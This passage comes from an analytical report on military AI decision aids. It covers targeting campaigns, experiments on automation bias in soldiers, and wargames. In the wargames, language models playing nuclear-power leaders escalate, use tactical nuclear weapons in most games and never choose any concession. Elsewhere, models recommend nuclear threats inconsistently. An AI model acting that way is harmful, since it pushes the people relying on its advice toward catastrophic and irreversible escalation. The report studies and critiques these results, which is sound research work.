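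At the end of 2025, nearly four years after the full-scale invasion, Ukraine was still independent and held about four-fifths of its territory, though Russian attacks continued. Fast targeting probably contributed to its survival, along with Western weapons and Ukrainians' willingness to fight. It is impossible to say how much fast targeting contributed, because there is no Ukrainian army without these tools for comparison.

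### Comparing the four campaigns

| Campaign | What officials counted | Change in output | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Enemy dead | No AI; units inflated the figures | North Vietnam won |
| Gaza | Targets produced and struck | From 103–188 struck a day to 429 | Hamas much weaker but not eradicated |
| Somalia | Strikes | From 64 to 153 in two years | Al-Shabaab still fighting in late 2026 |
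| Ukraine | Hits confirmed on video | Kills reportedly doubled in a month | Independent at the end of 2025, with the war unfinished |

In Gaza and Somalia, much higher output did not produce the result the government wanted. Both cases, like the Iran war, are evidence against the idea that striking more targets is enough. They don't show that the extra strikes made the political result worse, because Hamas or al-Shabaab might have been stronger if the bombing had been slower. The civilian deaths are terrible in themselves, but they don't settle that question.

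The comparison is also biased toward disappointing wars. Investigators examined Gaza and Somalia because many civilians died there. A campaign that an AI aid helped win quickly and with few deaths might have attracted much less scrutiny.

A more serious problem is that in both places the military loosened its rules around the time it began relying on AI. This may not be a coincidence, since a government that wants more strikes has a reason to do both. If so, studying more campaigns of this kind won't separate the effect of the software from that of the policy. The two may not be fully separable anyway, because in Gaza a policy of bombing tens of thousands of junior fighters would have been very hard to carry out without the software.

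Ukraine's better result may reflect the kind of war it is fighting as well as its better measure. Its points are more clearly connected to its aim than the number of buildings bombed in Gaza was to eradicating Hamas. But Ukraine is also defending its own territory against an army it can see, while the other three campaigns tried to defeat armed groups living among civilians or to break a distant government's will. Even poorly designed counts of enemy losses would probably be more useful in Ukraine's kind of war than in the others.

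The Pentagon may already have records of which strikes in Somalia used Maven. If it released them, researchers could compare strikes made with and without the software in the same months and under the same rules. That would give a much better estimate of Maven's effect on civilian deaths than the existing evidence does. Its effect on al-Shabaab would be harder to estimate, because a group's strength depends on the whole campaign and not on any one strike.

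## Whether people still weigh the recommendations they are given

Several research teams have tested how soldiers and officers respond to AI advice, and mostly found people doubting or ignoring it. Rubber-stamping is nearly the opposite problem, and its standard example has become Israeli officers' accounts of checking the Lavender software's targets in about 20 seconds each. If reviewers accept whatever the software suggests, nobody is left to notice that a target is mistaken or not worth striking.

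Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice against the evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, such as bombing a school because the software marked it as a barracks, and errors of omission, such as missing a missile launcher because the software gave no alert. The opposite is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a recommendation because it comes from a machine.

Distrust of a decision aid can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected what it showed them.

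### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting aid

The largest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July. Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting aid. They tested the replica on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the plan, which was to have participants judge simulated targets using intelligence from either human analysts or AI and measure how much the source affected their decisions.

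*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, a result few critics expected. The gap was widest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a computer, especially because it comes from the military that critics most often accuse of doing so. But a gap in approval between two sources shows only which one people trust more. If participants approved, hypothetically, 90 percent of strikes recommended by human analysts and 80 percent of those recommended by AI, they would be clearly averse to the software but still approve most of its recommendations.

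The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. According to the abstract, such "explainable AI" features also led to more thoughtful evaluation. That is encouraging, but closing the gap is an improvement only if the additional approvals went to strikes that deserved them. A persuasive explanation can also lead people to approve a bad target. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely.

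Aversion to algorithms may depend on what is at stake. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people evaluated answers to economic questions and showed no systematic preference for human answers. The people and the task were very different from those in the Israeli study, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the Israeli finding that doubts about the software grew with the expected harm. Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

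### Cadets who received wrong advice

Testing for automation bias in the strict sense requires a task with a right answer. Kahn and colleagues gave such a task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were 25 or under, had some university education, and had done the same experiment in 2022.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had a guide to wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds they did ten timed ones, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct. They also told participants that the adviser's extensive testing and training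 was either complete or still under way.

The main comparison covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves.

| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |

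The 3.9 percent figure understates how often cadets followed wrong advice, because it is a share of all trials with AI advice, and the advice was wrong in only about half of them. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

The last row of the table probably exaggerates aversion. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they switched to it. The results cover 516 trials, close to the 520 or so expected from 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, so they seem to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who was already right when correct advice came had no reason to switch, but would apparently count as rejecting it. Kahn and colleagues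 acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the software from confidence in a first answer. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that cadets resisted wrong advice than that aversion was over ten times as common as automation bias.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. The public's practice score was barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of that difference. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. Training may well be the reason, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it.

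The study's most encouraging result is that cadets were more willing to follow an adviser they thought was well tested. They switched their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when they believed this, and in 4.6 percent when they thought the adviser was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made almost no difference. This is roughly how people should weigh a recommendation, but it depends on honest information about testing. A commander who oversold a new system could lead cadets to trust it too much.

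### Labels that made no difference

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment on shooting at targets rather than only identifying them. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers each controlled a simulated remote weapon while watching 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or walked past friendly troops. They could fire by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed this only after positive identification of hostile intent.

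Some clips had on-screen labels like those from object-recognition software, some right and some wrong, while other clips had none. If the trainees had relied on the labels, correct ones should have improved their decisions and wrong ones should have made them worse. Neither had a statistically significant effect.

The trainees seem not to have used the aid even where they needed it. In one of the two series of clips, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, which means they sometimes shot people holding cameras. A correct label could have prevented these mistakes. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people trust their own eyes over a new technology.

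With only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, which gave them a reason to ignore the labels altogether. Similar warnings in a military may lead users to ignore an aid, which would then have no effect on the campaign.

### What senior officers say they trust

Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). The military draws its future generals and admirals from these colleges. The officers read about an imaginary war in which the Army uses a new AI technology, then rated their trust in the technology. The survey randomly varied nine details, including the technology's precision, how far people controlled it, how many civilians died and who regulated it. This design, called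 a conjoint experiment, can estimate how much each detail affects trust.

On a scale from zero to one, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 when people and software shared control and 0.59 when the software acted alone. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, reducing trust by 0.31 between the lowest number of deaths and the highest. International regulation raised trust. Whether China or Russia also had the technology made no clear difference, although Hegseth's January memorandum treats competition as the main reason to move fast.

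Most of these averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so the officers were selective about AI rather than hostile to it. One wrote that they could never fully trust AI "no matter how good it is", but accepted that it would be a big part of the future.

The survey measures what officers say, which may differ from what they would do with a recommendation on the screen. It also gave them the number of civilian deaths, the detail that influenced them most. In a real campaign, officers have to decide before they know this number, and they may never learn it. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) also relies on a small sample of nearly 100 responses, which gave over 800 ratings, from officers who don't represent the whole military.

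Younger people may demand less of AI. Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with inaccurate systems, particularly ones that contributed a lot to the mission. This seems at odds with the caution of the West Point cadets, although Lushenko's survey measured stated trust and the West Point study recorded choices.

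### Losing a game and changing the wrong thing

All of these experiments study one decision at a time. Over a longer period, people also have to use results to learn which advice to trust. In *Black Box Warfare* and the other military studies, nobody had to work out weeks later which recommendation had caused a failure.

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied a small version of this problem at Georgia Tech, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. They analyzed 26 video-game players, each of whom commanded five aircraft in a simulated naval battle. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Players made one decision a minute for up to seven minutes. They could see a running score, but the effects of each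 launch were delayed, and the final result came only at the end.

The timing of the defense mattered most, and the timing of attacks mattered less. Players scored best when they launched defenders late and a few at a time, but the defense adviser tended to recommend sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. A player who lost should therefore have questioned the defense adviser's recommendations first.

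After a bad result, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defense. Others changed their defense but did not move toward the attack timing that worked. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players tended to blame the wrong decision, and therefore the wrong adviser. After a good result, players mostly kept their attack timing, so they learned less from success than from failure.

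That conclusion rests on what players did, because the researchers had not yet analyzed the reasons players gave. Holding aircraft back after a defeat might have been a sensible precaution. The "best" strategy was only the one that scored highest in these games. The study also had few participants, and the researchers did not recruit any of them for military experience.

Even so, the game was far easier to learn from than a war. Each player had six attempts and saw the result within minutes, whereas a government may wait two months for the first political effect of a decision and can't fight the war again. Suppose one aid estimates what supplies the enemy army needs and another chooses which bridges to bomb. If the army keeps fighting after the bridges fall, even commanders who weigh the advice may well blame the aid that chose the bridges, whose recommendations they saw every day, when the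 mistake was in the supply estimate.

### More than a rubber stamp

In these experiments, people's decisions varied with the expected harm, the detail on the screen and what they believed about the software's testing, so they were not approving recommendations regardless of source or content. When they made mistakes, they often used the software too little. Rubber-stamping is therefore too simple as a general account of how military users behave.

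This only partly favors those who want faster decisions. Officers who distrust a good aid will repeat its work by hand and lose much of the promised speed. A staff that ignored correct warnings about a school would be no better at protecting it than a staff without the software. Critics also have to explain which conditions lead doubtful users to follow an aid's recommendations.

Lack of training could be one reason people overtrust AI. Kahn and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in which overtrust followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to be overconfident. People who know a little about AI may be more at risk than novices or experts. That should worry the Pentagon, which roughly doubled the number of Maven users in under nine months.

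In March 2026 Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reported similar worries. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's work on adapting its forces, said users had to be able to criticize what AI showed them and avoid being misled by a false picture. A former senior military official who had worked on AI in combat settings thought the Pentagon, in its rush to deploy the models, might not have taken steps to keep users' judgment sharp.

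Anthropic worried that people might use its model without being trained to evaluate the output. A company official said it had not confirmed that the model was reliable enough to compile target lists. The company also had no way of knowing how the military was using the model, and it learned only afterward that planners had used it for the January 2026 raid into Venezuela. The former official guessed that AI companies had at most one or two people on site to help users. Vendors have an interest in distancing themselves from a bad strike, but the company was also admitting that it did not know how the military used its product.

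Language models may also be harder to resist than the aids in the experiments, because their answers come with fluent arguments, while those aids mostly offered a label or a short recommendation. Researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, reported in January 2026 that people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the models even when they knew the answer was wrong. They called this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

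These findings are compatible with the military experiments, because a soldier deciding whether to kill someone has a strong reason to check a recommendation and a person asking a chatbot an ordinary question has little. But military staffs also use language models for summaries and draft plans, where no single sentence looks like a decision to kill. Automation bias could easily be worse in that work than when approving a strike. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* recommends training commanders and technical staff as well as operators, which makes sense if errors can enter before a strike reaches approval.

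### Ten judgments against a full shift

The West Point test took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian clips added up to about four minutes. Experiments this short cannot show how someone handles the 300th recommendation of the day, or the last hour of a night shift, when there may be only minutes or seconds for each recommendation.

The advice in these experiments was also wrong unusually often, about half the time at West Point. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who spends the morning checking recommendations from an aid that is right 95 times in 100 will find few errors, and may reasonably decide to check less in the afternoon. More accurate aids could therefore make their users less careful, an effect that experiments with such unreliable advice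 would not reveal.

The procedure at West Point probably helped as well, because cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, much as Talbert recommends for analysts. An officer who opens a file that already describes a building as a weapons store has no earlier answer to defend. If this difference matters, simply asking officers for their own answer first could prevent some mistakes. The study couldn't test errors of omission, so its results don't cover options that software filters out before anyone looks. Participants also decided alone, whereas real staffs work in teams, which may settle too early on a plan that AI has drafted.

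Pressure from superiors may explain most of the conflict between the Israeli experiment and the officers' accounts of Lavender. According to those accounts, the army let officers use the lists without examining the evidence for each name. An officer could have distrusted the software and still followed that policy. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. In both versions, the army decided how much weight to give the software. Kahn and colleagues warn that orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies could do harm even if no individual user was biased.

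Participants in the experiments had no superior demanding more targets, no career at risk if they refused a strike, and no real lives at stake. Lushenko acknowledges that a survey can't reproduce the lost sleep and anxiety of a crisis. It is hard to predict how real stakes would change people's decisions. The prospect of killing civilians could make them more careful, as the Israeli results suggest, but fear for their own troops or anger after an attack could make them more willing to approve strikes.

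Participants also didn't have to work out whether a strike would help win the war. In Lushenko's survey, they read in the scenario what the technology contributed to the mission. In the other studies, they judged whether an aircraft was hostile, a person was a threat or a strike was acceptable. Those checks are essential, but striking a target that passes all of them may still serve no strategic purpose.

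The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have always left many alone, partly because they couldn't find or strike them all. In an article with Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Shereshevsky argues that decision aids weaken this restraint by supplying far more targets. Reviewers could then examine every recommendation properly, approve only lawful ones, and still take part in much greater destruction. Shereshevsky considers this a deeper risk than automation bias.

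As one remedy, Shereshevsky and Shany explore presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that somebody would have to define "high-value", and that the rule might encourage defenders to hide deeper among civilians. The argument is theoretical, and it is uncertain whether a government that wanted to bomb widely would have held back without the software.

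## What wargames show about AI advice in a crisis

Most of the experiments with soldiers and officers ended once a participant had approved or refused a recommendation. A wargame is an exercise in which people or AI models make decisions in an invented conflict. The other side responds to each decision, so a strike that looks sensible on the first day can lead to disaster on the fifth. Wargames are therefore better for studying the strategic effects of AI advice, and for a war between nuclear powers they are almost the only source of evidence.

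In the best-known games, language models played the national leaders and no person could overrule a bad choice, so the games did not test advice. Far fewer games have given human players an AI adviser.

### Language models as national leaders

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented nations through a 14-day crisis. The models chose among 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that all five models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, sometimes to nuclear use. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. This suggests that such training encourages restraint, though a single model is weak evidence.

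The same year, Lamparth and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared teams simulated by AI models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. By contrast, in a December 2023 game about a Taiwan crisis at George Mason University, the human team was proactive and at times aggressive, while the AI's recommendations were more reactive and defensive, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024). In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three newer models. All three struck civilian objects in some of the crises, and they accepted more expected harm to civilians late in a crisis than early on.

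Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a tournament at King's College London between three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely inspired by the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

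On every turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides chose at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more extreme one, to imitate an accident. Only the side whose choice was replaced was told that it was an accident.

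At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. Each model's rate is lower because often only one side used them.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
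| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times an accident had escalated a choice that was already extreme. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* stresses that all-out nuclear war was rare and that the models threatened nuclear action more readily than they took it.

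No model chose any of the eight concessions, even the smallest, however badly it was losing. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to the starting position. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats, displays or strikes for which Payne could observe a response. A government that followed such a model's advice would usually have faced a more dangerous opponent on the next turn. But those opponents were models too, and a human government might back down more or less often.

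Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). The concern is that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

### Whether the rules of the game produced the strikes

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames in the usual sense. Wargames exist to study human judgment, and a game with no people in it provides little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This is a fair criticism of some of the headlines, but it matters less for decision aids, because someone choosing an aid needs to know how the model behaves.

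Panda and Reddie also suggest why the models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, and much less has been published on how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. A model trained on published texts would therefore have a distorted picture. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie acknowledge that it is hard to know how training texts influence a model's output.

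In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, got quite different results. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In a third version, the analysts gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

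League and Dawson suggest that the escalation may come from the goal rather than the model. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains why their results differ from Payne's. They also point out that running one model a thousand times doesn't remove its bias, because every run shares it.

Payne's own records give their idea some support. In one scenario, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that instruction when explaining why it had to press its advantage. Every game also had a winner. A side that came out ahead won even if it had used nuclear weapons, while a side that gave up some territory to avoid using them could lose. Many real governments would rather give up the territory. GPT-5.2's record of no wins in four games without a deadline is therefore poor evidence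 that its restraint was bad strategy.

But the rules can't explain everything. In one scenario about alliance credibility, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. Claude and Gemini played the same scenario with the same menu and reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes within 16 turns.

AI models seem to play more cautiously when given a more cautious goal. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which 15 NATO defense attachés and other senior military representatives faced ChatGPT in the role of Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The organizers' instructions penalized escalation. Over five turns, ChatGPT pressured NATO by sending armed coast guard ships, banning some oil exports and staging media footage, without open fighting or direct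 nuclear threats. Experts on Russia thought the real Kremlin would have been more volatile. Wolfe attributes the restraint partly to the penalty and partly to the model's training on a broad range of texts.

Whoever writes a decision aid's instructions probably determines part of its advice, so testing the model without those instructions would miss their effect. If a headquarters tells the software only to settle a dispute on the headquarters' terms, it may get more dangerous options than if it also specifies which consequences would be unacceptable.

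### Asking a model for a recommendation

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to testing advice. They described a situation to a language model, named the country facing it, and asked the model to recommend a course of action. Two experts in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation in a crisis. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

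In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening force, or using force, and the force could be conventional or nuclear. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 percent of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear force. Less than 2 percent of any model's answers recommended using it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

These rates look far lower than Payne's partly because they are measured per decision rather than per game. Payne's two-player games averaged almost 16 turns, or about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). An adviser that rarely recommends something terrible can still be dangerous if people consult it throughout a long crisis and follow its advice. The rest of the gap probably comes from the different models, the aims of the game and the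 way each side reacts to the other.

The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who ask the same question an hour apart could easily get different advice.

Asking a model for more options would make it more likely to suggest an extreme one. If a model recommended a nuclear threat in one answer out of ten, ten independent answers would have a 65 percent chance of including at least one. An extreme option does no harm if officers reject it, but Jensen and colleagues worry that aids that offer nuclear threats so readily could help make such threats seem normal.

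The rate at which the models recommended nuclear threats or use depended more on which country they advised than on the wording they were given. Averaged across the models, the rate was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, because states have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

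The multiple-choice format probably kept the models from giving some sensible advice. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, while the original options were only to cooperate or refuse.

Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to the same questions, so they can't say whether the models are more aggressive than experts. They also didn't have officials read the recommendations and decide what to do. Researchers need wargames with human players to learn how advice affects decisions.

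### Officers with an AI adviser

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises that the US Army War College ran in July 2025. In the first, on July 1, army strategists in training used Donovan, a planning aid from Scale AI, to develop an American policy in response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final policy was far less aggressive than the one the software first proposed.

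That is encouraging, since it shows people can reject a model's aggressive proposal, at least in a classroom. But nobody knows what policy the students would have chosen without the software. If it would have been even milder, the first proposal could still have pulled them toward force.

Psychologists call this pull anchoring, the tendency of a first figure or proposal to influence later judgments even after people learn it was poor. Wilcox and Metcalf think they saw a clear case on July 18, in a game about US Army forces in the Pacific. The organizers had at first discouraged the team from using AI because of problems in earlier experiments. As soon as the organizers allowed it, the players asked Donovan for solutions.

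The AI's plan looked sound but ignored the limits on the team's resources. The players built on it and realized only 30 minutes into play that it couldn't work. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change the plan.

This looks like automation bias. It also supports Denzel's worry, from planning work at U.S. Forces Japan, that a coherent plan can take the place of a decision. Still, a confident colonel with a bad plan might have delayed the team just as long. To show that the software was worse, the college would have needed to compare the team with others given the same flawed plan by a person.

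The students in the first exercise also never mentioned Taiwan, an obvious concern in a crisis with China. Neither the scenario nor Donovan mentioned it either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models can't reason about something for which they have no precedent. The incident is weak support for such a large claim, because models have plenty of writing about Taiwan to learn from and the students missed it too. Donovan also ran on GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. The more modest lesson is that an aid may miss what its users miss when they describe the problem to it, and its agreement will then make them too confident.

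Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and it is best to treat it that way. An older exercise suggests the opposite reaction. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues studied AI in nuclear command and control, partly through a tabletop exercise with AI decision support for the players. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST's Efforts in an Age of AI* (2024) reports that the players discounted information from the AI tools and had more confidence in human sources.

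Both reactions could be real. The older players were dealing with nuclear weapons, and the Israeli study of targeting also found that people distrusted AI more when the expected harm was greater. Accepting a draft plan early in an exercise probably felt less dangerous. If so, an aid might influence a crisis most through the early drafts that set its direction, while leaders scrutinize the final order. Neither exercise was set up to test this.

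### Facing a rival that uses AI

An aid could also affect a crisis through what the other side believes about it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, whose ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups. One received an estimate of Purple State's AI capabilities, while the other knew only that Purple State had them.

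In the opening crisis, the two groups chose similar strategies. Over 60 percent of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures, and no player relied on military force alone. The groups also gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear war throughout the game.

A difference appeared in the last round, after Purple State launched widespread conventional attacks. Players who knew about the rival's AI made limited strikes and tried to leave a way out. Those who didn't know hit back harder, though still without nuclear weapons, and some argued for escalating to end the fighting. The difference was statistically significant and suggests that secrecy about AI could make a war more violent even if the AI works well.

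The games don't really support CSIS's conclusion that AI is as likely to calm a crisis as to worsen it. With only 29 players, a moderate effect on strategy could easily have gone unnoticed. Both groups also faced a rival with AI, and CSIS recognizes that future games should include a rival without it. The players had no AI adviser of their own, so the games are about suspicion of an opponent's software, not the quality of its advice.

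The discussions are still useful because they show experienced people worrying about speed. Players who knew about Purple State's AI considered attacking the part of its network that supports decisions, to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. In the other group, some feared that cutting Purple State's communications would leave its algorithms with old information and make their advice even worse. An attack meant to slow a fast opponent could therefore make it more erratic.

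### Deadlines and fast replies

A good test of speed would give one team an hour and another team a day to make the same decision. None of these games did that, but several offer partial evidence.

Payne set a final turn in 12 of the 21 games. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game it played with this deadline, compared with 17 percent of those it played without one. Opponents that had come to predict restraint repeatedly failed to predict the attack.

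These deadlines did not give the models less time to think, however. The models still made an assessment and a forecast on every turn. A deadline meant that a losing side would have no later chance to recover, which is a reason to gamble even with unlimited time to think. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from the effect of the scenarios' stories. The result is a warning about how people instruct an aid more than about haste. An officer who tells an aid that the campaign must succeed by Friday may get much more extreme advice than one who gives no date.

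Some participants in Wolfe's game said that the quick replies from their opponent, ChatGPT, created a persistent sense of pressure and kept them reassessing the risk. This supports the worry that a fast AI aid on one side leaves the other less time to deliberate, although no second group played against a slower opponent.

A quick plan doesn't always save time. Donovan gave the team at the Army War College a plan almost at once, but the team spent 30 minutes on it before discovering that it couldn't work. If the team could have written a workable plan by hand in 20 minutes, using Donovan would have put them at least ten minutes behind, even though a measure of the software's speed would have shown a large gain.

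Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a planning exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which 14 students took about five hours to analyze a mission, while two students with AI agents analyzed the same mission in two hours. The exercise scored the AI's work by its similarity to the human version, so a better analysis could have scored worse, and it didn't test either analysis against an enemy.

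### Whether the advice led to a better result

These games provide the least evidence on whether the advice brought the side that used it closer to its aims. In the CSIS games, the organizers had fixed Purple State's moves in advance, so that it would escalate whatever the players did. This made the players' choices easier to compare, but it also meant that a good offer would have had the same result as a bad one.

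When the attachés and outside experts in Wolfe's study judged the AI's strategy, they found its moves consistent from turn to turn, but its aim was not always clear. At one point it proposed a United Nations conference on the Arctic environment, which seemed unrelated to any Russian goal. It also created dilemmas for the allies. After it answered an attempted Norwegian inspection with a protest to the UN and staged footage, some participants wanted to keep pushing and others urged restraint. Dividing an alliance is useful to Russia, but without a stated goal nobody could say whether the AI had succeeded.

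Wolfe sensibly recommends giving the AI a clear strategic objective from the start, but in League and Dawson's game an explicit objective set off the nuclear strikes. The same instruction might make an aid's advice both more purposeful and more dangerous. An objective that includes limits, such as keeping the alliance together and avoiding nuclear use, may reduce the danger, but nobody has yet tested this with a human staff taking the advice.

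No published game seems to have given comparable human teams the same crisis, some with an AI adviser and some without, and measured how close each team came to its government's aims against an opponent free to respond. The Air Force's DASH experiments compared people with software, but scored plans rather than the results of a conflict. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) called for crisis games that vary whether players have AI support.

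Scale AI, the company that makes Donovan, also wants such comparisons, and its 2026 paper *Agentic Warfare* urges the Pentagon to require them in every major wargame that uses AI. According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the center held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment in Norway on November 28, 2025, to find out whether people and AI could work together in military wargames. The experiment used AI in every part of the game at once, which would make it hard to tell how much the AI's advice contributed.

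## Civil policy aids, where outcomes can be checked

Civil governments can test decision aids with a controlled comparison, which the wargames lack. A court hears thousands of similar cases, so researchers can supply an aid in half of them, withhold it in the rest, and compare the outcomes. Harvard researchers and officials in Dane County, Wisconsin, did this with a score meant to help judges decide whom to release before trial.

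### A bail score in Dane County

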